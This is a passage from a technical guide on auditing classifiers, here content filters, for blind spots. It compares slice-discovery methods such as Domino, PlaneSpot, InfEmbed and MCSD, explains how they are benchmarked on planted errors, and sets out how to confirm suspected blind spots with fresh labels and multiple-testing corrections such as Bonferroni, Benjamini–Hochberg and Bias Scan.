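In its last step, Domino describes each slice with a phrase. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. The subtraction removes what the whole class has in common, so a slice of missed spam would not just be described as "spam". On natural images, the top phrase out of thousands was the slice's true name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of error. Domino can only choose from a prepared list of phrases, so a slice that no phrase fits will get a wrong description.

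### PlaneSpot

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, suspected that clustering would work better in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, looks at one class at a time:

1. It takes the numbers in the classifier's last layer before the output, which are the classifier's own summary of each image.
2. It reduces them to two dimensions with a technique called scvis, a relative of t-SNE, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1.
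3. It adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w.
4. It fits a mixture model to the three numbers, and a standard statistical criterion sets the number of clusters.
5. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

The ranking favours clusters with both a high error rate and many errors. Among the invented filter's harmful messages, translation requests would score 100% × 1,500 = 1,500. Threats and insults would score 5% × 400 = 20, although they contain more than a quarter as many misses. This ranking suits an auditor who wants to find faults with a common cause.

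On planted errors, PlaneSpot did better with two dimensions, finding 85% of the blind spots, compared with 53% with sixteen. Flat maps can badly distort the distances between clusters, but this map only has to keep the failing images together, and the test measured how often it did.

PlaneSpot needs access to the classifier's last layer, which a vendor's filter does not provide, whereas Domino needs only the decisions. It is not clear whether the classifier's own embeddings or outside ones work better. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that outside embeddings improved precision by nearly 15 points over the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, probably because it has to represent the cue to use it. Plumb and colleagues found that the performance of methods using the classifier's own layers depended less on which visual features defined the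 blind spot. An auditor with access to both kinds of embeddings could reasonably try each.

### The weight between similarity and error

In both methods, one number sets how much errors count relative to similarity. In Domino, it is the exponent γ. At γ = 0, labels and decisions drop out of the formula, and Domino becomes ordinary clustering, whose groups are coherent but need not contain any fault. When γ is very large, only labels and decisions matter, and Domino sorts inputs by outcome. All of the invented filter's misses could then end up in one group with a very high error rate and no common theme.

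Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. A value above 1 makes sense because Domino reduces a long embedding to 128 numbers, each of which contributes a factor to the probability, while the label and the decision contribute only one each. They advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does fairly well on them.

The choice makes a large difference. Plumb and colleagues tuned both methods on 20 artificial datasets with known blind spots.

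| Domino's γ | Blind spots found | PlaneSpot's w | Blind spots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0 | 57% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.025 | 95% |
| 15 | 70% | 0.05 | 88% |
| 20 | 60% | 0.1 | 87% |

An auditor can't tune the weight this way, because that requires already knowing the blind spots. There may also be no single best value. Spotlight, an earlier method that searches the embedding space for dense areas of high loss, found the same share of blind spots on average at two settings of its minimum slice size, but whether it found the broad or the narrow ones depended on the setting. Running several settings and reading all the results takes longer but is less likely to miss either kind.

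### Tests on planted errors

Researchers need to know which errors a method should find in order to score it, so they create the errors themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Each has a trained model with at least one known weak group. They created these groups by making a subgroup rare in the training data, giving it wrong labels, or tying the class to a misleading cue, as when most X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain.

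The Domino paper scored each method by precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Rare subgroups were the hardest to find. On photographs with misleading cues, a baseline that only sorted inputs by true class and predicted class did better than Domino's mixture model. This baseline is worth trying first because it takes a few lines of code.

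Precision-at-10 is lenient. A method can score perfectly by returning ten members of a group of a thousand, and those ten may suggest a narrower fault than the real one. Plumb and colleagues give an example from Domino's published results, where the planted slice was people with glasses but the images returned all showed men with glasses. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model was biased by gender.

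Their own benchmark, SpotCheck, is stricter. The classifier has to detect whether a simple drawing of coloured shapes contains a square. The researchers gave wrong training labels to every image in one to three chosen groups, such as striped squares next to small text. The resulting models were almost always wrong in those groups and right 99% of the time elsewhere. A planted blind spot counts as found if the algorithm's groups that lie at least 80% inside it together cover at least 80% of it. Because the full list of blind spots is known, groups that match none of them can be counted as false discoveries.

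The researchers repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The last column of the table comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran the same methods on the public part of Domino's benchmark.

| Method | SpotCheck: found | SpotCheck: false discoveries | COCO: found | Domino's benchmark, rare subgroups: precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
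| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 28.7% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 52.5% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 18.1% |

Every method did much worse on photographs than on drawings, despite the looser thresholds. The ranking also changes with the test. PlaneSpot comes first on SpotCheck and COCO but last on Domino's benchmark, so a claim that one method is the best should carry little weight.

On both drawings and photographs, methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more of them, which matters because most earlier tests planted only one. Methods also did worse on narrow blind spots ("elephants with people") than on broad ones ("zebras"), except for Spotlight on the drawings. A large part of the failures on SpotCheck came from merging several blind spots into one group. Plumb and colleagues looked at the ten cases where PlaneSpot did this most. In eight of them, a person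 could clearly see separate blind spots on the two-dimensional map, but the clustering step had joined them. This is a good reason to look at the map as well as the list of slices.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. When Plumb and colleagues left a group out of the training data instead of mislabelling it, none of 50 models developed the intended blind spots. Mislabelling 30% of the group produced them in only five. Mislabelling the whole group works reliably, but few real training sets contain a group that is entirely mislabelled.

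### Grouping errors by cause

How alike two errors look doesn't always show whether they have the same cause. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) therefore group inputs by the training examples that affected the model's predictions on them. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test input would change if one training example were removed and the model retrained. Each test input has a list of influences, one for each training example. InfEmbed compresses this list to about 100 numbers and clusters the results with k-means.

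There is no weight to tune. If only the last layer counts, the similarity between two inputs is

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × x·x′

where y is the true class, p the predicted probabilities and x the last-layer representation. The first factor is large when the classifier is wrong in the same direction on both inputs, and the second when it represents them similarly. Errors and similarity simply multiply.

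One group that InfEmbed found in a standard image classifier contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training examples that most harmed the classifier's performance on this group all showed clock hands, which resemble thin snakes. A method based only on appearance or topic might not have grouped the two together. In a partial repeat of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted blind spots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was higher (15% compared with 7%).

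In the study's test on text, a news classifier with four categories made 475 errors on 7,600 articles. Nine of InfEmbed's groups contained 452 articles in total, and the classifier's accuracy on them was only 3%. One group consisted of 45 business articles that the classifier had called world news, perhaps because they named countries. Another group had 139 articles. The reference label was "science and technology" for 94% of them, but the classifier had called 93% of them business. These articles were about technology companies, so business may have been the correct label. If so, an auditor would need to fix the labels rather than the classifier.

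The method groups inputs partly by the error itself, so business articles that name countries and were classified correctly are probably in other groups. An accuracy of 3% in this group therefore does not mean that the classifier gets 97% of all such articles wrong. Plumb and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. If an algorithm returns only the other 10%, the model appears to fail on all images of this kind.

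The same caution applies to *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which clusters only errors. It works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It changes each concept in turn to find which ones most affect the wrong decisions, clusters the errors by their scores on those concepts, and reports the concepts that best account for each cluster.

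The explanations can be quite specific. Classifiers that rely on the background are known to misclassify photographs of land birds on water, but the model tested here got about 80% of them right. CB-SLICE traced one group of errors to land birds that the model had wrongly classified as medium-sized, which led to errors because about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Across four datasets its precision-at-10 was between 78% and 100%, and only one other method matched it, on one dataset. CB-SLICE requires somebody to supply the concepts, and to train a model of this type if the classifier isn't one already. If a text filter's concepts didn't include "asks for a translation", for example, the method could not name that fault.

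### Measuring coherence directly

Yu and colleagues object that earlier methods rely on clustering to produce coherent slices but never measure coherence. They propose a measure called manifold compactness, which is the average number of a slice member's k nearest neighbours in the embedding space that are also in the slice. If k is 10 and members have on average eight of their ten neighbours in the slice, the compactness is 8. For a random tenth of the data, it would be about 1. Larger slices automatically score higher, so only slices of the same size can be compared fairly.

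Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each input a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximizes

Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i. A cap on the sum of the weights limits the size of the slice. Here λ sets the balance between error and similarity. At zero the algorithm picks the inputs with the highest loss, whatever they are, and at a very high value it picks a tight cluster whether or not the classifier fails there. To find a second slice, the user removes the first and runs the algorithm again. On Domino's benchmark, MCSD's precision-at-10 was 47% to 61%, depending on the type of error, against 36% to 53% for Domino.

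MCSD is also one of the few methods tested on a task close to content moderation. Yu and colleagues trained a language model to detect toxic comments, using a public set of about 244,000 comments. The model caught 61.2% of the toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice that MCSD found. In the slice that Domino found, it caught 56.1%, close to the overall rate. Among harmless comments, MCSD found a slice with a false alarm rate of 39%, compared with 9% overall.

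To learn what the missed toxic comments had in common, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from all toxic comments, then checked its answer themselves. Most comments in the slice spoke positively about minority groups, and the classifier seemed to treat this as a sign that a comment was harmless. This blind spot is plausible, and a table of topics might not have shown it. Because the explanation started from only ten comments in the slice, an auditor should test it on new ones before acting on it.

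### Starting from a description

Most of these methods find a group first and then describe it. *HiBug2* (2025) reverses the order for images. It generates attributes suited to the task, tags the images with them, and searches the combinations for high error rates, much as an algorithm can search rules over features. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that tags are too crude for many faults. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "hidden" do not specify that a bicycle is partly hidden by a person.

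GH-ESD starts from whole hypotheses. A language model proposes some from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night", and others from captions of a sample of the images. A second model, which takes images as input, then scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits each hypothesis. Finally, GH-ESD checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. For each hypothesis, it takes the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score, fits a line to error against score in a moving window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

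The researchers tested the method on about 12,000 images in which object detectors had made mistakes. Three specialists defined the types of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD did better on missed objects (79%) than on false detections (64%). It produced 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 74% of the hypotheses relevant to a real failure, compared with 36% of the combinations. The same model had helped to write the hypotheses, so the gap may be somewhat inflated.

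The approach would transfer easily to text, where an auditor could directly test a hypothesis such as "asks for a translation of a threat". However, hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached a precision of 62%, and those from the captions alone only 21%, so the method depends heavily on failures that a language model can already predict. The slope test could also reject a complete blind spot. If a filter misses every message that fits the hypothesis, the error rate is 100% at scores of both 0.6 and 1, so the slope is zero. Comparing error rates between messages that fit the hypothesis and messages that don't would catch this case.

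### Adding reports and metadata

An operator usually knows more about an input than the classifier does, such as when it arrived and from what kind of account. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested whether such information helps find clusters of errors. They ran Domino's mixture model on chest X-rays, using embeddings of the image, the radiologist's report and the technical metadata. To explain a slice, they looked for words that were more common in its reports than in the reports for correctly classified images of the same class.

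Metadata helped most when it recorded the cause of the errors. For a classifier that had seen too few side views of enlarged hearts, precision-at-10 was 62% with images alone and 91% with metadata alone, because the metadata lists the view. When training images were mislabelled, precision-at-10 was 67% with images alone, 51% with all three sources together and 36% with metadata alone, and more than half of the metadata-only runs found no valid slice. An auditor can't know beforehand which source records the fault, so it makes sense to run the search on each one separately as well as on all three combined.

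### Rare harms and the need for labelled misses

These methods find patterns among known errors, but they can't identify which unlabelled inputs are misses. A random sample of 10,000 of the invented filter's messages would contain about 100 harmful ones. The filter would have missed about 20 of those, including 15 translations. Domino's 25 clusters would outnumber the misses. A person could read all 20 in a few minutes and would probably notice the translations without an algorithm.

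The medical study suggests roughly how many errors clustering needs. Each test set held 300 images, and the classifier had a planted weakness on 20% of them, or about 60. With mislabelled training data, the clusters were unstable at that size, and all the embeddings did better when the share rose to 30%. In few audits of rare harms does the failing group make up even 20% of the data.

Balanced test data can also make a method look better than it is. On a standard set of bird photographs, Domino's precision-at-10 was 100% in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but only 53% to 72% in the one by Konforti and colleagues. The models and set-ups differed, but one possible cause is the validation data. Konforti and colleagues replaced the official validation set, in which the background no longer correlates with the type of bird, with images drawn from the training set. The failing combinations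 are rare in those images, as they tend to be in live traffic.

Clusters of false alarms are much easier to find. A team that reviews all of the filter's alerts already has thousands of labelled false alarms, most of them on job applications. For comparison, it also needs harmless messages that raised no alert. A random sample of the messages without an alert will do, because 99.8% of them are harmless. Any of these algorithms should then find the cluster of job applications quickly.

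The auditor needs many more labels to find clusters of misses, and sampling by risk score does not help much because messages in a blind spot have low scores. A language model could label 100,000 random messages, which would include about 200 misses. But a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would report about 1,165 misses, of which about 985 would be labelling errors. A clustering algorithm would then mostly find clusters of those errors. A person should first check all the reported misses, which would take a few days.

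Once there are enough confirmed errors, people can help to sort them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies errors in detecting toxic comments. An algorithm picks errors that may belong to the same slice, and an annotator answers whether they share a pattern. The most effective versions pick the errors whose membership is least certain. On several slices, these versions reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available answers. This reduces the work of sorting known errors but not the work of finding misses, which is usually greater for rare harms.

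## Checking that a suspected blind spot is real

A search for clusters of errors will usually find some even if the classifier has no blind spot, and every coverage map has a worst region. A suspected blind spot may be an accident of which inputs the auditor labeled. It may also be a real cluster with the wrong description, so that the classifier correctly handles most inputs that fit the description. The auditor needs to rule out both possibilities before anyone spends time on a repair.

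### The worst of 1,000 regions

Suppose a classifier has the same error rate, 5%, in each of 1,000 regions, and the auditor labels 20 inputs per region. The average sample contains one error, but luck spreads the counts out:

| Errors in 20 labels | Expected number of regions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 358 |
| 1 | 377 |
| 2 | 189 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 or more | 3 |

About 16 regions show four or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 20%, though none is actually worse than the other regions. A confidence interval for each region does not solve the problem. With four errors in 20 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%, which excludes the true rate. The interval accounts for chance in one sample, but the auditor has selected the unluckiest of 1,000 samples.

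*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) shows how often this happens with real data. The researchers trained classifiers on tables of personal and financial records, then searched for groups defined by up to four conditions, such as "female and married", in which the classifier was worst at ranking positive cases above negative ones. A basic search returned the five worst-looking groups in each of five datasets, and only one of the 25 passed a significance test on separate data. The groups averaged between 22 and 29 records, close to the allowed minimum of 20, because chance produces the most extreme results in small samples.

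A search that gave extra weight to large groups with a balance of positive and negative cases did much better. In a census dataset of about 200,000 people, 99 of its top 100 groups passed the test, but in a dataset of 690 credit applications, none of 41 groups passed. When an auditor has few labels, most of the worst-looking regions are therefore probably due to chance.

### Labelling the suspects again

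The most convincing check is to draw new inputs from the suspicious regions and label them. In the example, the classifier would make about one error on the next 20 labeled inputs from each of the 16 regions, as it would in any other region.

A larger second sample works well for separating real problems from chance results. Suppose the auditor labels 100 new inputs in each of the 16 regions and requires at least 13 errors to confirm a blind spot. A region with a true error rate of 5% would reach 13 about 0.15% of the time, so if all 16 regions had that rate, the chance of at least one reaching it would be about 2%. A region with a true error rate of 20% would reach it about 97% of the time. The second round requires 1,600 labels, compared with 20,000 for the first.

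The labels that made a region look suspicious should not count towards the new estimate of its error rate. If a region had four errors in its first 20 labels and five in the next 100, pooling them gives an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 5% from the new labels alone.

Collecting new labels only in flagged regions does not help find a bad region that looked normal in the first round. A region with a true error rate of 20% has only a 59% chance of showing four or more errors in 20 labels. If the auditor follows up every region with three or more errors, the chance of including such a region rises to 79%, but about 75 ordinary regions also qualify, and the second round requires at least 7,500 labels.

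When new labels are unavailable, the auditor can randomly split the existing ones before searching for blind spots. Siegl and colleagues split each dataset into four equal parts, one each for training the classifier, finding groups, testing them and evaluating the results. Splitting is less practical when harmful inputs are rare, because each part may contain only a few of them.

The auditor also has to decide which new inputs belong to the region without looking at whether the classifier got them right. An algorithm like Domino clusters partly by error, so if the auditor uses it to assign the new inputs, the fresh sample will again contain too many errors. Membership should depend only on the input itself, based on its embedding, its attributes or whether it fits a written description of the region.

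### Correcting for the number of regions

The auditor can also require stronger evidence when there are more regions. The usual measure is a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as many errors as were observed if the region were no worse than average. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false finding, commonly 5%, by the number of regions. For 1,000 regions, the p-value must be below 0.00005, so the auditor would need to find at least seven errors in 20 labels.

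That prevents nearly all false findings, but a region with a true error rate of 20% would reach seven errors only 9% of the time. The two remedies work better together because, if the auditor uses new labels for the test, the correction has to cover only the 16 regions that went into the second round.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged regions that are false findings. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for an audit of m groups at a chosen rate α:

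1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k / m) × α.
3. Flag the groups with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose 16 regions go into the second round, three have p-values of 0.0005, 0.004 and 0.009, and all the others are above 0.05. With α at 5%, Bonferroni sets the limit at 0.0031 and flags one region. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three, because the third p-value is below its limit of 3/16 × 0.05 = 0.0094.

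How strictly to limit false findings depends on what the auditor will do with the result. For clinical trials, *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) recommends limiting the chance of any false finding when the aim is to confirm a claim, and controlling the false discovery rate when the aim is to explore many candidates. An audit can follow the same rule. A few false leads do little harm in a list for engineers to investigate, but an auditor who reports a blind spot as confirmed should meet the stricter standard.

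Overlapping regions complicate the calculation, because an error in one may also count in another. *ATHOS* (2026) analyses 221 overlapping groups of patients in an HIV drug trial, where the overlap implied an average correlation of 0.27 between groups. Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is valid for any kind of overlap but is stricter and would flag only the first of the three regions above. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead resamples the audit data many times and each time records the largest deviation in any group. This accounts for the actual overlap, so it loses less power than Bonferroni.

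Both Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg require the number of tests in advance, which an auditor who explores interactively may not know. The tool in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each significant finding adds to it. The auditor can then keep testing regions in any order.

### Significant but too small to matter

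With enough labels, a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If the overall error rate is 5% and the classifier makes 700 errors on 10,000 labeled examples in a region, the difference is almost certainly real, but few people would call an error rate of 7% a blind spot.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a group's disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, rather than whether it exceeds zero. The method computes a lower confidence limit for the disparity. If the limit is above the tolerance, the auditor can certify a violation. If the limit is above zero but below the tolerance, the disparity is real but may be acceptable. If the limit is zero, the data do not show a disparity.

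Tang and colleagues also provide more sensitive tests for early warnings. At the settings in their simulations, the most sensitive one has about a 12.6% chance of a false alert in large samples when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance, compared with 5% for the certification test. That rate is reasonable for deciding where to look next, but they warn against treating such an alert as a certified violation.

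### How Bias Scan searches every combination of attributes

So far the auditor has had a fixed list of regions. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2017) search all the subgroups that a set of attributes can define, and correct for having searched them all. A subgroup consists of one or more allowed values for each attribute, such as "language is Ukrainian or Polish, and length is short". Four attributes with five values each define about 920,000 subgroups, and a fifth such attribute raises the number to about 29 million.

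Their method, Bias Scan, scores each subgroup by comparing two explanations of the data. Let pᵢ be the classifier's predicted probability that input i is positive, and let yᵢ be 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. Under the null hypothesis, the predictions are right everywhere. Under the alternative, the true odds in subgroup S are q times the predicted odds, and the predictions are right everywhere else. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the alternative makes the observed outcomes, at the value of q that fits best:

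score(S) = max over q of [ log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) ]

Both sums run over the inputs in S. An auditor uses q above 1 to look for underestimated risk and q below 1 to look for overestimated risk.

The same formula works for errors if yᵢ is 1 for an error and pᵢ is the average error rate. With an average error rate of 5%, four errors in 20 labels score 2.8 and 40 errors in 200 labels score 28. The error rate is 20% in both samples, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence.

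Scoring millions of subgroups one by one would take too long, so Bias Scan chooses the best set of values for one attribute at a time while holding the others fixed. A mathematical property of the score lets it sort the attribute's values and then check only about as many sets as there are values. For 20 values, that means about 20 sets instead of 1,048,575. It then moves to the next attribute and continues until the score stops rising. The search may stop at a subgroup that can't be improved by changing any one attribute but isn't the best overall, so the algorithm repeats it from several random starting points.

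The highest score can look high by chance, because it is the best of millions. To test for this, Zhang and Neill repeatedly simulate outcomes as if the classifier's predicted probabilities were exactly right, run the entire search on each simulated dataset, and record the best score. The p-value is the share of simulated searches whose best score is at least as high as the real one. Because each simulated search also picks the best of all the subgroups, no further correction for the number of subgroups is needed.

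If the auditor repeatedly simulated the audit of the 1,000 regions with a true error rate of 5% everywhere, the worst region would have five or six errors about nine times in ten, and seven or more about 3% of the time. A region with four errors would therefore be unremarkable, while one with seven would have a p-value of about 0.03.

### What Bias Scan found in court data

Zhang and Neill applied the method to data on 6,172 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The scores underestimated the risk for people with more than five earlier offences, of whom 72% reoffended, compared with a predicted 60%. They overestimated the risk for people with no earlier offences, of whom 29% reoffended, compared with a predicted 38%.

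The researchers corrected the predictions for earlier offences and ran the scan again. Among 1,101 men under 25, the predicted rate was 50% and the actual rate was 60% (p < 0.005). Among 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS risk score was 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, the predicted rate was 38% and the actual rate was 21% (p = 0.035). The scan did not find significant racial bias.

The scattered risk scores in the second group call for caution, because there is no obvious reason why predictions should be too high at scores of 3 and 6 but not at 4 and 5. The p-value is evidence that the predictions are biased somewhere, but not that each condition in the description belongs there. Zhang and Neill reduce this problem by subtracting a penalty for complicated subgroups. The penalty removed race and the number of earlier offences from the women's description and lowered its score only from 17.0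 to 16.0.

A low p-value also doesn't mean the estimated size of the bias is accurate. When Zhang and Neill searched half of a dataset and checked the results on the other half, the significant biases had the same direction in the second half but were smaller. An auditor who uses the scan still needs new labels to measure how bad the region is.

### Scanning for misses and false alarms

The original Bias Scan tests predicted probabilities. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, adapt it to the decisions a classifier makes at its threshold. To find false alarms, they keep only the harmless inputs, set yᵢ to 1 for an alert, and use the average false alarm rate as pᵢ for every input. The scan then looks for subgroups whose false alarm rate is above this average.

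For recall, they keep only the harmful inputs and use the average recall as pᵢ. They look for subgroups with unusually high recall because they were studying whether some groups of people face more alerts than others. An auditor looking for blind spots should instead look for unusually low recall by searching with q below 1. Counting misses instead of alerts and searching with q above 1 gives the same result.

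For the invented filter, the average miss rate is 20%. A sample with 15 harmful translation requests, all of them missed, would score 24. Very few harmful inputs are enough to reveal a complete blind spot. The chance of missing seven in a row at a miss rate of 20% is about 0.00001, which is low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 regions. Finding those seven is harder, because at a prevalence of 3% it requires labeling about 230 random inputs.

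Error rates can differ between groups even when the classifier has no fault. Menghani and colleagues give the example of two groups, one in which everyone has a 51% chance of reoffending and one in which everyone has a 49% chance. With a threshold of 50%, perfectly accurate risk estimates produce a false alarm rate of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. They therefore allow error rates to differ in proportion to the difference in underlying risk, and the auditor chooses the proportion. Likewise, a content filter may raise more false alarms in a region full of borderline messages because those messages are harder to classify.

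Comparing a region with its closest counterpart can show what causes the errors. In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) compare each subgroup of a protected class with similar people outside the class, for example Black women with non-Black women. Their scan can look for higher or lower rates in the subgroup. An auditor could use it to compare translated threats with untranslated ones, and likewise for scams. If the filter misses only the translated versions, translation is probably the cause.

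All of these scans need recorded attributes. For free text, the auditor would have to supply attributes such as a cluster number, the language and the type of request.

### Real errors with the wrong description

A cluster of errors can pass every statistical test and still mislead people. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, gives examples of the groups a search algorithm returns, including one with three defining conditions and a 95% error rate. It treats such groups as candidates and warns that a long combination of conditions is not evidence that each one explains the errors.

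In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from these groups. They used a model that detects objects in photographs and chose five types of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each type, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices of images with many errors. A third set of slices contained random images in which the model had missed the object.

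Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each looked at 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw up to 20 images and described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses, and 70 of those hypotheses (51%) were correct.

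| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Average images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. A team that acted on the wrong ones would have collected data or retrained the model needlessly.

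Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when their descriptions fitted the slice well. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. People also often described the same images differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

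The exact percentages are uncertain because accuracy measured on only 15 matching images can easily be off by 20 points, so some verdicts were probably wrong. The study also used only one model, and students rather than specialists. Still, it found no visible link between how neat a description was and whether it was correct, which is a serious problem for the usual practice of judging slices by how coherent they look.

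Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the algorithms pick the failures out of a larger group that the model otherwise handles well, as in Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people. From the invented filter's 400 missed threats and insults, an algorithm could return 20 that are all plainly threats. The description "threats" would fit all 20, yet the filter catches 95% of harmful messages in that region.

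### Gathering everything that fits the description

The way to check a suspected blind spot is to collect all the inputs that fit its description, including those the classifier got right, and measure the error rate again. Searching for keywords is rarely enough to find them all. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) found in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that, in a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location. A longer list of phrases, which they wrote after reading 30% of the location reviews, matched 65% of them.

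Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model instead. The user enters a description, which SemSlicer turns into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" A strong model can answer the question for a few examples, which then guide a cheaper model in answering it for every text in the dataset. The texts with a "yes" form the slice. Labeling 6,000 online comments cost about $1.70 with the most accurate automatic set-up, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

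Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices in four datasets where the true membership was already known. They compared accuracy in each slice with accuracy on the whole dataset, using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for differences between two proportions. The classifiers did significantly worse on seven of the true slices. Using SemSlicer's versions of the slices, the researchers found the same seven and one false finding. In that case, a slice of texts about gay people, the classifier's accuracy was 71% on the true slice but 64% on the slice the language model selected.

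Mistakes about which inputs belong to a slice more often hide a problem than create one, because inputs that don't belong bring the error rate closer to the average. Accuracy was 83% on the comments that people had annotated as mentioning homosexuality and 88% on those SemSlicer selected, compared with 93.5% overall. If half of the harmful messages in a supposed sample of translation requests were something else, the invented filter's miss rate would appear to be 53% instead of 100%. A person should therefore check a random sample of the inputs that got a yes and of those that got a no. Some apparent mistakes will turn out to be correct. The researchers judged that 24 of the 40 comments SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly did belong.

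SemSlicer decides only which inputs fit the description. In a live audit, someone still has to label which of them are harmful.

The auditor's first description may also not capture what they meant. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender, got many that merely contained words like "she", and changed the description to texts about power imbalance. Such revisions are useful, but each new description is another hypothesis, so the auditor should test the final one on labels that weren't used to choose it.

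### What a reviewer should require

Before accepting a blind spot as confirmed, a reviewer should ask for evidence that the auditor took these steps:

1. Wrote the description as a yes-or-no question that another person could apply without seeing the classifier's decision.
2. Chose the error rate, the comparison group and the smallest difference that matters before collecting new labels. For a blind spot, the rate is the miss rate among harmful inputs.
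3. Recorded how many regions and descriptions the search covered, including those that came to nothing.
4. Drew new inputs at random from everything that fits the description, whether or not the classifier raised an alert, and checked a sample for membership.
5. Had people label the inputs without seeing the classifier's decision, and counted near-identical messages as one when calculating the uncertainty, since 15 copies of the same scam are not 15 separate pieces of evidence.
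6. Calculated a lower confidence limit from the new labels alone, corrected it for the number of candidates in the final test, and compared it with the difference chosen in step 2.
7. Compared the region with its closest counterpart before saying what causes the errors.

For the invented filter, suppose translation requests are one of ten candidates. The auditor will call a region a blind spot if its miss rate is at least 26%, which is 20 points above the 6% found elsewhere. A sample of 1,000 new translation requests contains about 30 harmful ones, and the filter misses them all. After correcting for ten candidates, the lower limit on the miss rate is 84%, far above 26%. Seven harmful requests, all missed, would also be enough, with a lower limit of 47%. With two, the limit would be 7%, and the region should stay on the list as unconfirmed until someone labels more of it.

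## Finding confident errors that nobody expected

An auditor can use maps and clustering algorithms to decide where to look for blind spots, but these methods rely on errors that somebody has already labelled. An auditor who has few labelled errors, or who wonders what the map has left out, has to choose which unlabelled inputs to read next.

### What a review of uncertain cases leaves out

Attenberg and colleagues point out that most standard methods for choosing inputs pick those on which the classifier is least confident, so they find only known unknowns.

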